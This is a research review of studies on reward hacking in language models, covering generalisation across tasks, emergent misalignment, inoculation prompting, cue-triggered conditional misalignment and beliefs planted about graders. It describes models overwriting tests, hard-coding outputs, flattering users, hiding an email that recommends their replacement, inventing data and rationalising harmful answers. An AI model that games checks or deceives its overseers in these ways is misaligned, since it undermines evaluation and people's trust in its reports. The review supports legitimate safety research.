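Nishimura-Gasparian, Dunn and colleagues (2024), in *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*, built eight sets of multiple-choice tasks in which a bad answer earned the top score. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model that is now very old, on four of them:

- The user states an opinion and asks whether the model agrees with a related claim.
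- The user states a false belief and asks a factual question about it.
- A character misses an event, such as leaves blowing onto his raked sand, and asks about it. The answer that fits his outdated belief scores 1.
- The prompt lists the points that the grader will give each answer, and a wrong answer has the most.

They kept the other four, which they considered more serious, for testing:

- The model chooses between a decent action and an unethical one that wins people's approval.
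- The unethical action earns the model a reward instead.
- The model chooses between a sound program and one that only returns the outputs expected by three listed tests, one of which is wrong.
- The model, as an email assistant, decides whether its owner should read a message accusing it of misconduct.

In the main experiment, the model wrote private, unscored reasoning before each answer. The researchers sampled five answers to each prompt, trained the model on the highest-scoring ones, and repeated this for 15 rounds. Afterwards the model chose the bad answer 2.6 times as often on average across the four test sets. The rate rose by 19 percentage points for the choice of program and 1 point for the email.

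The trained model also reasoned more often about what the user or grader believed and how its answer would be evaluated, according to GPT-4 Turbo's labels of samples from before and after training. The researchers suggest that reward strengthened this kind of reasoning because it helped the model score well in every training set, and that the model then carried it over to new tasks. Turner's pizza example illustrates the same mechanism.

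The sample answers suggest a more mundane explanation. On the program task, the trained model reasoned that it should choose by the listed tests alone, and the prompt does specify that nothing else will count. On a task about hospital scheduling, it chose to rush a dangerous operation because the prompt gave it the goal of minimising waiting times. It didn't mention anyone's approval in either case. It may have learned to look for a measure of success in the prompt and pick the option that does best on it. The email prompt contains no such measure, and results on the email test changed least.

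This experiment compared the trained model only with the same model before that training, so we can't tell how much of the rise any further training would have caused. The researchers controlled for this in another experiment. GPT-4 wrote the training answers after being told that it wanted people's approval more than anything else in the world, and GPT-3.5 learned from them through fine-tuning or from 20 examples in its prompt. One control model saw no examples, and another saw answers that GPT-4 wrote when told to be helpful, honest and harmless.

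On held-out tasks, models that had seen the approval-seeking answers exploited the scoring 1.3 to 2 times as often as the best-performing control. But the honest examples also raised exploitation in most settings. The researchers suggest two reasons: almost any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, and examples teach it how to answer questions of this type. Part of the 2.6-fold rise could have the same causes.

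Another experiment used only flattery as training data, so it is the most direct test of the three of whether sycophancy leads to larger exploits. The researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on 500 of its own answers that agreed with the user's opinion, and another copy on 500 unselected answers. The sycophantic copy exploited the scoring more than the other copy on every set of tasks except the program choice and the email. Training on flattery therefore made the model more likely to take unethical actions that win approval, as the approval hypothesis predicts, but not more likely to exploit the faulty test.

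In the main experiment, the program choice rose more than any other test result, perhaps because the training included prompts that state the points for each answer. But GPT-4's approval-seeking answers covered those prompts too, and fine-tuning on the versions with written reasoning did not raise the program choice. The result for code is unstable, and all the evidence comes from one small family of models. At least half of the training prompts rewarded a bad answer, a far higher share than in ordinary training.

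### Learning from examples of cheating

Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models on low-stakes cheating in *School of Reward Hacks*. This account is again second-hand. According to *RH-Detect* (2026), the data consist of short language and coding tasks whose prompts name an exploitable measure. To invent an example, a prompt might ask for a chapter summary and say that a program will score it by counting words from the chapter's title. Each task has one answer that games the measure, in this case perhaps by repeating the title ten times, and one that makes an honest attempt. The pairs allow a clean control, because a second model can be trained on the same prompts with the honest answers.

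Wang and colleagues report, without giving rates, that the trained models exploited new environments and sometimes misbehaved more broadly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives a similar summary. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, point out that most of the demonstrations are deliberate exploits, whereas real training data would contain a few accidental ones. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues call the tasks toyish and unrealistic. When every prompt describes its own loophole, a model might reasonably treat using it as the task.

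*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* avoids that last problem because every scenario makes clear that the exploit is unethical and forbidden, so the model can't take the prompt as an instruction to cheat. The scenarios come in five levels of harm, the mildest so minor that nobody is likely to complain, which lets researchers test escalation directly. Training on the mild cases generalised. But the model was trained to imitate examples of cheating, without a grader, so the result shows what a model picks up from such examples.

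Khalifa and colleagues studied what happens when a model sees a few accidental examples of exploits before reinforcement learning. In their task, the model combines numbers to reach a target, for instance 2, 3 and 4 to make 10. It receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and it can edit both. It earns reward if the test file returns "True", so it can succeed by solving the puzzle, changing the target, or rewriting the test. A separate check, not used in training, records whether it solved the original puzzle.

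OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 sample solutions and occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer. The researchers kept every sample that passed the test, as developers commonly do, and about 1.2% of those samples contained cheating. They trained smaller models to imitate the samples and then applied reinforcement learning. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating on 96% of puzzles. Without the imitation stage, only two of eight models learned to cheat. When the researchers removed the cheating samples before the imitation stage, Qwen2.5-7B hardly cheated at any point during reinforcement learning.

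They then gave the trained models ordinary programming problems from HumanEval, a standard benchmark, with up to three tests visible and the rest hidden. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% to 38% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 4% to 41% in a version specialised for code. Penalising cheating during the puzzle training reduced the 38% to 15%, so much of the increase seems to come from having cheated on the puzzles.

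Qwen2.5-7B overwrote the test file on the puzzles, but on HumanEval the models stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in their programs. Khalifa and colleagues infer that the models learned a disposition to exploit the score, not a single technique. This is plausible, but the new problems came in the same two-file format as the puzzles, which is a strong cue that the old exploits might work. The transfer also went from a larger exploit, reward tampering, to a smaller one, specification gaming. Khalifa and colleagues leave open whether the effect extends beyond code.

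### Eight settings before and after reasoning training

Developers of commercial models don't set out to teach cheating, so the effects of their ordinary training matter more. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues addressed this in May 2026 with a suite of eight settings. The last column of the table suggests causes other than seeking a grader's approval.

| Setting | What counts as an exploit | What else could cause it |
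|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Offering the link for rating the service less often to rude customers than to friendly ones | Tact, or a conversation that runs out of turns |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a new email assistant more often than one that recommends a new Slack assistant | Avoiding replacement for its own sake |
| Sales | Reaching a quota by recording invalid sales | Zeal to finish |
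| Multiple choice, stated score | Picking a wrong answer that, according to the prompt, will score highly | Reading the score as a hint or an instruction |
| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Picking a misaligned action that brings high reward | A rule-breaking character |
| Data entry | Inventing an answer to a task whose file is empty | Zeal to finish |
| Programming, easy and hard (two settings) | Passing every unit test, including a wrong one | Zeal to finish, or a habit of fitting code to tests |

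The customer-service measure is how much more often a model leaves out the link with rude customers than with friendly ones. If it leaves out the link with 30% of rude customers and 10% of friendly ones, its exploit rate is 20%. A negative difference counts as zero. This design is closer to ordinary approval-seeking than anything else in the suite, because the grader is a person and the model can influence who grades it. The measure is imperfect because conversations stop after the model has sent ten messages, and an angry customer could use those up before the model says goodbye.

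Every frontier model the researchers tested exploited most of the settings at least sometimes. To find out what reasoning training contributes, they compared four models with public weights before and after it. The exploit rate was 32% to 170% higher after training. The smallest rise was in OLMo 3, whose earlier version had already learned by imitating two other reasoning models, including DeepSeek's R1. In the other three, the rate rose by at least 56%. In a comparison that included DeepSeek-R1-Zero, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* also found substantially more reward hacking on identical tasks after reinforcement learning.

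Averaged across models, the rate rose in all but one setting. The relative rise was 301% in the three coding settings and 43% in the other five. All of these models had trained on maths and programming problems with checkable answers, and some had also trained against reward models on a wider range of tasks. A model that had learned only to fit code to unit tests shouldn't have become more likely to fake a sale.

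The suite also gives some evidence on whether the exploits are deliberate. If models reason their way to an exploit, more reasoning should lead to more exploitation. All six models that the researchers ran at low and high reasoning effort exploited more at high effort, but for three of them the difference was within the error bars. The two Claude models exploited the most, or nearly the most, with no reasoning at all, which looks more like reflex. In the sales setting, more effort reduced exploitation by the Claude models but increased it in OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

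When the researchers told the models to skip any data-entry task they couldn't solve, the models invented answers much less often. The rate was below 3% for every model except xAI's Grok, at 7%. The original prompt had explained that the scoring code checks for an answer to every task, so a model trying to get a high recorded score would have kept inventing answers, unless it took the new instruction to mean that the scoring had changed. A model that was trying to finish its assignment, or was unsure what its user wanted, would have stopped. The same kind of offer worked less well on the programming tasks.

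### Shared skill, shared surface form and shared target

Different exploits can become more common together because they use the same skill, because the tasks are similar, or because they serve the same goal. Only a shared goal supports the approval hypothesis, and any of the three could explain the experimental results so far.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes what looks like transfer of skill. Models trained to find loopholes in historical regulations found more of the loopholes planted in unseen fictional and synthetic rules than models trained directly on those rules, the best by more than 15 points. Practice on complicated rules apparently makes a model better at finding loopholes, whatever its goal. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* gives a small example from programming, in which two models were fine-tuned on some kinds of exploit and tested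 on others. The models found one of the other kinds, replacing a working function with a mock-up, only after the fine-tuning.

Skill can't explain everything, however. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discuss Claude's tendency to hack rewards but don't demonstrate it. The training could raise or lower the rate of reward hacking, even though it gave the models no practice at hacking. Hu and colleagues describe the work as preliminary. The documents may have changed the model's idea of how an assistant like Claude behaves. That would be a change of character and need not involve a new target.

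Transfer between code and conversation is harder to attribute to surface form, because the two have hardly any format or technique in common. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained models to score highly with a fixed reward model while evading an exploit detector. Training on programming tasks alone raised sycophancy, defined as abandoning a correct answer when the user disagreed, from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training on sycophancy alone raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. The models were not rewarded for the other behaviour in either case.

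This is the best evidence among these experiments for a general effect, but it lacks an important control, a model trained on the same programming tasks with an accurate grader. The baseline is the model before reinforcement learning, so the comparison includes every side effect of that training. For example, a model that has changed a lot in training may also abandon its answers more easily. The control would show how much of the rise comes from learning to exploit.

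Beigi and colleagues' detector, by contrast, transferred well only between sycophancy and padded answers. Trained on either one, it recognised the other with a score of 0.75 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. Transfer to or from code scored only 0.55 to 0.62. However, the detector uses the reward model's activations, so the gap shows that the reward model represents the exploits differently. It doesn't show how the trained model represents them.

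*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) examines the trained model's own activations. Steering directions computed from programming exploits also reduced reward hacking on 400 non-coding tasks from *School of Reward Hacks*. When a model was steered towards reward hacking while it wrote short stories, it lied more. The direction therefore seems to capture something broader than a coding trick, possibly dishonesty, and a dishonest character has no particular interest in a grader's approval.

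*Reward hacking without egregious misalignment in an RL only* describes a narrower effect. Its models learned to exploit rewards through reinforcement learning, without first imitating cheats. They learned context-specific strategies and sometimes found new ones in new environments, but they generalised very little beyond seeking success or reward where it was fairly easy to get. This resembles a weak form of the approval hypothesis more than a rule-breaking character, although eagerness to finish the task would look much the same. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* offers more direct evidence on a shared target. It reports that models trained to hack rewards respond more to planted beliefs about their grader on short Python tasks.

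### The smaller rise outside code

If reasoning training taught models to please whoever scores them, we would expect them to exploit customer ratings as readily as unit tests. The gap between 301% and 43% seems to be evidence against that, but weaker evidence than it first appears.

Both figures are relative increases, which depend heavily on the starting rate. Suppose training raised exploitation from 5% to 20% in a coding setting and from 40% to 57% in a sales setting. The relative increase would be 300% for coding and about 43% for sales, even though sales rose by more percentage points (17, against 15 for coding). Comparing the settings requires absolute rates for each kind of setting before and after training.

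Gains in competence also inflate the coding figure, which includes data entry. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that the models often struggled to make progress on data entry before reasoning training, so they could not cheat. Some of the increase therefore comes from models becoming able to do the task. Fitting a program to a wrong test also takes some programming ability, though the researchers tried to keep the exploits easy.

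The remaining gap could still come from a single target that the model pursues mainly in familiar settings. A model that learned about graders from unit tests may not recognise an angry customer as one. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues expect exploitation outside code to rise more once developers train on a wider range of tasks, and researchers could test that on later models. But the more the approval hypothesis relies on context to explain weak transfer, the harder it is to distinguish from the view that models learn a bundle of separate habits, which also predicts a large effect near the training tasks and a small one further away.

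Habits alone don't easily explain why exploitation rose outside code at all. A more general change in reasoning might, since a model that has learned to think longer and look harder for a solution will notice more loopholes of every kind. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues say they can't distinguish this explanation from the spread of exploits rewarded in training, because they have no access to the training tasks or the models' attempts at them.

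The multiple-choice questions with a stated score are a promising way to separate these explanations, because picking the marked answer takes almost no skill. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same programming problems, one with faulty tests and one with corrected tests, and then give both these questions. If only the copy trained with faulty tests became more likely to choose the wrong but high-scoring answer, better reasoning would be a poor explanation. The four pairs of models don't allow this comparison, because the models in each pair differ in all of their reasoning training, including honest practice.

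## What changes when the exploit is permitted

Suppose a developer trains two copies of a model on the same programming problems, some of which have faulty tests. One copy sees an ordinary prompt, which implies that its programs should work. The other copy's prompt adds that it is fine to pass the tests by any means. If training teaches a model only to get a good verdict from its grader, this permission should make little difference, because the grader gives both copies the same reward for the same cheat. If training teaches a model that it is the sort of assistant that breaks rules, the permission should make a large difference, because the second copy hasn't broken any.

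Adding such a line is called inoculation prompting, and developers remove the line after training. They mainly want to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in unrelated situations.

### From faulty tests to wider misbehaviour

Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment in 2025. They trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user, and it went on to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (recounted in Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*). The model learned by imitating examples, so training can shift a model's whole character even without a grader to please.

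In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied whether rewarding exploits has the same effect. This account is second-hand, from papers that build on theirs. They used coding environments from Anthropic's real training and added invented documents and hints that made the exploits easy to find. The models learned to cheat and then misbehaved more widely. They cooperated with malicious people, reasoned about harmful goals and worked against human oversight. The most reliable remedy was a training prompt that presented the exploits as acceptable. The models still cheated on the tests, but they mostly did not develop the wider misbehaviour. The remedy worked less well when the team rewrote the prompts of finished attempts to permit cheating and then trained a model to imitate those attempts.

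Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment with public tools. They trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems whose tests they had altered to be wrong. The prompt hinted at two exploits: ending the program before the tests run, and storing the expected answers. They then averaged ten measures of misbehaviour. Eight came from long conversations in which another model probed for bad conduct, and two came from office scenarios in which the model could gain by harming a person, for example by framing a colleague.

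Without permission to use the exploit, misbehaviour rose in step with cheating, and it did not rise in runs that never learned to cheat. The five runs that did learn had misbehaviour scores between 0.25 and 0.36. When the prompt described reward hacking as "aligned behavior in this case", models that cheated scored about the same as models that had never learned to. The exploit earned the same reward with and without permission, so the reward alone can't determine everything a model learns from it.

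The effect doesn't appear in every experiment. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated Anthropic's experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with several open models. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, their models cheated consistently but misbehaved more widely only in some runs. A prompt that asked the model to hack produced the highest average misbehaviour, though someone replying in the discussion of the post agreed that the low rates and wide error bars make it hard to say much about that result. Jose and Stastny's finding that permission helps therefore rests on a handful of their own runs, with one model and one set of problems, and on Anthropic's report of the same effect.

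### Permission learned from documents

If permission works because the model comes to see cheating as acceptable, developers should be able to teach that view in advance. Jose and Stastny tried this with synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on invented documents so that it comes to believe what they state. They generated about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix weaknesses in their tests. The finetuned model described reward hacking in positive terms, kept doing so under hostile questioning, and rated its own cheating more favourably than the original model did.

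After reinforcement learning, the model given the invented documents behaved worse than the models that had received no permission to cheat. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, above every run in the earlier group, and its average was higher on all ten measures. It had also learned to cheat sooner, but that doesn't explain the gap, because both groups ended up cheating on nearly every problem, after which training had little left to change. The documents had already raised misbehaviour in one of the office scenarios before any reinforcement learning, so part of the difference came directly from them.

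Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened a link between reward hacking and bad character that the model had learned from its original training text. A second experiment supports the idea that such links matter. They wrote about 19,000 documents claiming that reward hackers prefer consequentialist answers to ethical questions, ones that judge an act by its results. Training on the documents alone or rewarding cheating alone barely changed the model's answers to such questions. A model trained on the documents and then rewarded for cheating gave consequentialist answers much more often.

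The approval hypothesis doesn't explain that result, because the grader scored programs, not ethical views. The simplest account is that the model learned that it was a reward hacker and took on the traits it associated with reward hackers. The harmless trait makes this a clean test of the character explanation, because a general loosening of safeguards wouldn't push a model towards one school of ethics.

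The failure of the first set of documents is also a reason for caution about any experiment that uses documents to change a model's beliefs. A model can state and defend a new belief while its later learning still follows the old association. Jose and Stastny's corpus of about 200 million tokens was tiny compared with the original training text, and they acknowledge that a larger or more specific one might have worked.

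### Why asking for a behaviour weakens the lesson

Inoculation could work for a duller reason than character. Treat the choice between an honest program and a cheat as a single decision, and let p be the probability that the model already gives to the cheat. When a developer trains the model to imitate a cheat, the push towards cheating is proportional to

1 − p.

Suppose the model would cheat 2% of the time under an ordinary prompt and 60% of the time when asked to. The push from training is then 0.98 in the first case and 0.40 in the second, because the request makes the cheat less surprising and leaves training less to change. This argument applies to any behaviour, whether or not it breaks a rule.

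In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained small models to imitate flawed examples, with and without a prompt that asked for the flaw, and then tested them with ordinary prompts. In one of their four settings, every training answer was a program that hard-coded the output of the one visible test. Models trained with a request for such programs later cheated less and solved more problems than models trained without one. With two of the four wordings of the request, Qwen2-7B solved more problems than it had before training. This is presumably because it still learned from the examples how to follow instructions and write valid code.

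The researchers also tested a setting that involved no misconduct. They trained a model to rate restaurant reviews, using data in which every review that mentioned ambiance was positive and every other review was neutral or worse. The model learned to rate reviews higher for mentioning ambiance, but it did this much less at test time if the training prompt had stated that such reviews score higher. The model was only copying ratings, so this result can't be explained by the model learning to play a character that breaks rules or to seek a grader's approval. Across the settings where the team could measure this, prompts that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training also tended to prevent more of it afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90.

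A prompt may also work simply by being there. Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, show that a fixed, arbitrary training prompt can stop a learned trait from appearing when the prompt is absent, because the model ties the trait to the prompt, an effect they call conditionalization. Rewording the training prompt from example to example weakens the tie, which brings back wanted traits along with unwanted ones. Wichers and colleagues partly checked for this and found that irrelevant instructions, such as a ban on writing C#, worked much worse than requests for the cheat. The content of the prompt therefore matters, but a comparison of models trained with and without permission should include a third model trained with an unrelated line in its prompt.

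These experiments used imitation only. In reinforcement learning the model generates the attempts itself, so permission changes which behaviours appear in training as well as how surprising they are. Wichers and colleagues found signs that the protection fades with longer training, and two of the six models they checked became more willing to misbehave when asked to.

### Misbehaviour behind a cue

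Dubiński and colleagues tested whether inoculation and other remedies remove wider misbehaviour or only confine it. They asked models eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, once plainly and once with a cue from the training data. For models trained on insecure code, the cue could be an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. If users in the training data had requested the insecure code for a class, the cue was a note about teaching materials and legitimate purposes.

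| Training | Model | Misaligned answers, plain question | Misaligned answers, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code mixed with ordinary chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code mixed with ordinary chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | GPT-4o | about 0.1% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0 | 7.1% |

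Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. The cue triggered more than bad code. GPT-4.1 gave sexist answers to a question about gender roles when the question came with a teaching note. The last row matters most here because a request for teaching purposes is a kind of permission. Betley and colleagues had concluded that such requests prevent emergent misalignment, and they do when the questions come without the cue. The effect varies between models, and GPT-4o hardly showed it, at 0.3% with the teaching note.

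Inoculation prompts left similar traces. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on 90 innocuous answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, it later gave its name as Hitler in 31% of replies to prompts in a particular format. Most copies trained with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" rarely or never did so when tested without it. Restoring that prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back at substantial rates in some copies.

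If the prompt worked by giving permission, a prohibition shouldn't have the same effect. The model seems to have linked the persona to the prompt's wording. This weakens the case that inoculation works by changing what the behaviour means to the model, at least when the model learns by imitation.

Two changes that made training more like reinforcement learning reduced the problem. The first was to train models on their own answers. In this test, a prompt asked for confident wrong answers to trivia questions, and models learned to give them. With that prompt restored, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned replies 11.6% of the time when it had learned from its own answers, compared with 21.6% when it had learned from another model's. With a prompt that asked for right answers, it gave no misaligned replies. The second change was to include written reasoning in the training answers. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate fell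 to 3.1%, from 18.4% in an earlier run without reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues think the reasoning spells out an innocent explanation for the wrong answer, such as that the user wants one. However, learning from its own answers didn't help Qwen3-32B, and the team didn't test reinforcement learning itself. Their results suggest that Anthropic's prompt may have worked better than theirs because Anthropic's models wrote their own attempts and reasoned throughout.

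Conditional misalignment makes it harder to use low scores on ordinary questions to decide between explanations. The models that Jose and Stastny permitted to use the exploit looked almost like models that had never cheated. The permitted models may have picked up no bad character, or they may have one that appears only when the prompt resembles their training.

### When the exploit is forbidden

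If permission keeps a model from seeing itself as a rule-breaker, then rewarding it for breaking a rule it has been taught to hold as its own should do the most damage. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b a character by training it on a short constitution, then rewarded it for breaking the constitution's rules. These rules told it to be honest, avoid harm, never game an evaluation, and prefer certain cheeses and American interests. The rules about cheeses and American interests were easy to track because the model had no such preferences before.

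One experiment rewarded the model for answering harmful requests that had been rewritten as mathematics problems, and penalised it for answering the same requests in plain form. Character training slowed the change but didn't stop it. After 60 steps, the character-trained models gave harmful answers to 60% of the rewritten requests, compared with 82% for the original gpt-oss-20b. By 120 steps the two rates were about equal. Removing the rule against harm from the constitution made no difference to the delay, so that rule didn't cause it.

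In the other experiment, the models trained on coding tasks with exploitable tests that Yudelson, Ivanov and Greenblatt had built. The team then gave the models impossible tasks and told them to stop if the tests were wrong. On one set of these tasks, the original model's cheating rose from 3% to 38%, while two character-trained models reached 52% and 13%. On the tasks from *School of Reward Hacks*, which look quite different from the coding environments, the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original.

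Neither kind of reward produced the broadly malicious behavior that the character explanation predicts. Extreme answers to open questions stayed at or below 0.5% in every model. Harmful acts in simulated office tasks did become more common after the first experiment, and slightly more common after the second. The reward mostly changed how the models handled their own rules. By the end of the first experiment, before 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models argued in their reasoning that the rules didn't cover the case. The original model did so before 34% of its harmful answers. It often gave no justification and treated the request as an ordinary problem.

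A model that rationalises its cheating gives itself permission to cheat. This might protect its character as an inoculation prompt does, by letting it cheat without seeing itself as a cheat, although the researchers didn't test this. The original model is evidence against the idea, since it rationalised far less and its character didn't deteriorate either.

### A user who claims to be the grader

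Another test by Khursheed and colleagues comes closest to testing the approval hypothesis. They took the original gpt-oss-20b, without character training, and added a paragraph before some requests. In it, the user claimed to be one of the people who score the model in training, said that hedged or partial answers get low marks, and asked the model to keep this private. During training, the grader rewarded harmful answers when the paragraph was present and penalised them otherwise.

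Before this training, the model gave no harmful answers with or without the paragraph. After 150 steps, it gave them to 96% of requests with the paragraph and to under 1% without it. In its reasoning before 94% of those harmful answers, the model gave the grader's preference for full answers as a reason to comply, and before 22% it noted that the conversation might be a test.

The 94% result shows that a claimed grader's wishes can become a model's stated reason for breaking a rule after a short period of training, but not that ordinary training produces a model that knowingly works for its grader's approval. The experiment was a single run on one model, and the claim to be a grader was the trigger that the researchers rewarded. They chose it because the model had no prior tendency to respond to it, and they intended to show that almost any trigger would do. When the same kind of reward was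 used with a mathematical trigger, the same model usually gave no reason for complying, so its reasoning seems to pick up whatever justification the rewarded prompt provides.

Rewording the paragraph gives a little more evidence. The trained model also complied when a paraphrase avoided the key words, and it complied less often when the user denied being a grader. The denials reused almost all of the original words, so a model reacting only to vocabulary should have treated them like the original. The model had apparently learned something about what the claim to be a grader meant, as the model trained with suggestibility labels may have done.

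### What each explanation can absorb

When the prompt permits the exploit, a model that uses it is no longer breaking a rule. A model that simply follows the prompt can also earn full reward without giving priority to the grader, as in the invented example with 100 coding episodes. A supporter of the approval hypothesis can therefore say that permission works because training is less likely to teach a separate target, while a supporter of the character explanation can say that it works because using the exploit is no longer a misdeed. Both explanations predict less misbehaviour later, so Jose and Stastny's main result fits either.

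The approval hypothesis has more difficulty explaining the bad behavior that permission prevented. Framing a colleague in an office scenario wins no one's approval, and praising Nazis is unlikely to please a grader. A model that treats every situation as graded could in principle do such things, but only if it predicted that the grader would approve. The experiment on consequentialist answers is even harder to explain this way, and it separates the two accounts more clearly than any other result here, because the trait that spread was harmless, unrewarded and linked to cheating only in the model's training text.

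The character explanation has a difficulty too, because models can cheat without a rule-breaking character. Models with permission cheat as readily as models without it. The models in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* learned to exploit their graders without developing a villainous character, as did gpt-oss-20b in Khursheed's experiments and the late o3 checkpoints. If a rule-breaking character caused the cheating, these models should have had one. The character looks more like something that rewarding cheating sometimes produces, depending on what the model already associates with cheaters. The approval hypothesis, learned habits and zeal to finish remain candidate explanations for why models cheat in the first place, and the permission experiments give little evidence about which is right.

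Researchers could learn more by training models to cheat with and without permission, then telling both that the grader's preferences have changed, which none of these teams did. If permission works by keeping the grader and the developers in agreement, the permitted model should follow the new preferences less. If it only affects the model's character, both models should follow them equally.

Inoculation also affects flattery, and the character explanation fits this effect poorly. Wichers and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 2B on arithmetic questions in which the user always proposed a correct answer and the model praised the user and agreed. The model then agreed with wrong answers as well. Most training prompts that described the user's solution as correct reduced this agreement, both on the same arithmetic and on unfamiliar tasks. Training prompts with instructions to praise the user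 reduced praise afterwards, but left agreement with wrong answers as high as before or higher. If both behaviours came from a single aim of pleasing the user, we might expect a prompt that explained away one to weaken the other too. Each prompt mainly weakened the behaviour it described, as we would expect if the two were separate habits. The effect was fragile, though. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" gave poor results.

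## Changing what a model believes about its grader

Permitting or forbidding an exploit changes what the exploit means to a model, but not what the model believes about its grader. The most direct test of the approval hypothesis is to change only what a model believes its grader likes, because the rival explanations all predict that this would have little effect on the model's behavior.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) planted beliefs of this kind by using invented documents to teach models what reward models prefer. The models then acted on those preferences, as a reward-seeking model would, according to a one-sentence summary in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the only source used here for the study. The summary doesn't separate preferences the models had practised exploiting from those they had only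 read about, and only the second kind could provide evidence of a general aim. The models may also have followed the preferences in order to be helpful, taking them as a guide to what people want. The researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI designed their own method to rule out that explanation.

### Planting a belief with invented documents

The easiest way to change a model's belief about its grader is to state the grader's new preference in the prompt. The Apollo and OpenAI researchers did not rely on this because the beliefs they wanted to plant were false and often odd, such as that OpenAI's leadership insists on a certain kind of loop, and a model would probably doubt them if it read them in a prompt. A capable model might also recognise the claim as part of a test and do what it thinks the tester wants.

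*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) gives some support to the worry about doubt. It describes models trained to accept whatever facts appear in a special block of the prompt. These models believed the facts more firmly than an ordinary model that read them, but gave way when someone pushed back over several turns. Beliefs planted by synthetic document finetuning held up better.

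The Apollo and OpenAI team therefore used synthetic document finetuning, the technique with which Jose and Stastny tried to present reward hacking as acceptable. It has four steps:

1. The researchers write several paragraphs about a world in which the belief is true.
2. A language model breaks this description into single facts.
3. The same language model expands the facts into thousands of documents, such as blog posts, internal memos, news articles and academic papers.
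4. The researchers train the target model on the documents the way it first learned from the web, by predicting the next piece of text.

Each invented world had about 4,600 documents, roughly 10 million tokens in total. One document is the script of a screencast in which an engineer tells colleagues that OpenAI's graders reward a certain way of building lists, and cites a 96% pass rate for code that uses it. Another is the transcript of a staff meeting at which a vice-president quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on the importance of double quotation marks.

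The documents describe what graders and other parties reward, but they never describe a model that complies. If they had shown compliant models, the target model could have imitated them, and a change in its behaviour would not be evidence of reward-seeking.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) found that the main factors in making planted beliefs stick were consistency between documents and clear repetition of the central claims. Realism mattered much less. Swapping fictional institutions for famous ones, or removing every sign of credibility, barely changed the models' beliefs. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some of the tests.

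A model can also hold a belief without using it. In early trials, the Apollo and OpenAI team's models answered direct questions about the planted facts correctly but often didn't bring those facts up while doing a task. The standard recipe is partly the cause, because it puts a marker at the start of each document and mixes ordinary web text into the training to keep models from mentioning the planted facts in unrelated conversations. The team dropped both measures. *practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, a post from Apollo Research, describes the team's changes to the recipe.

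Dropping these measures makes it slightly easier for a model to recognise a planted belief as planted. To check for this, the team used other language models to scan about 80,000 outputs, then read the most suspicious ones. They found one output that questioned whether the information about the model's grader was a red herring. The scan could detect only doubts that appeared in the outputs.

### Four authorities and three matters of taste

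The team wrote documents about four parties whose preferences might govern a model's behaviour, which it calls authorities:

- **The grader** is an automatic OpenAI program that scores code during training.
- **The users** are the worldwide community of developers who work with AI coding assistants.
- **OpenAI's leadership** stands for the developer, and sets the preferred style as company policy.
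- **EU law** is a fictional regulation that makes the style compulsory. It has no natural place in a model's situation, so it serves as a baseline.

The preferences concern three common choices in Python programming. A programmer can build a list in one line with a list comprehension, or start with an empty list and fill it in a loop. Text can go in single or double quotation marks. When an error occurs, a program can catch it and return a fallback value, or stop at once. None of these choices has a right answer, so a model has little reason to switch between the options except to please someone.

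With four authorities, three choices and two sides to each choice, the team needed 24 invented worlds. It matched the total length of each world's documents to within about 500 tokens, so that the model would not train more on one authority than another.

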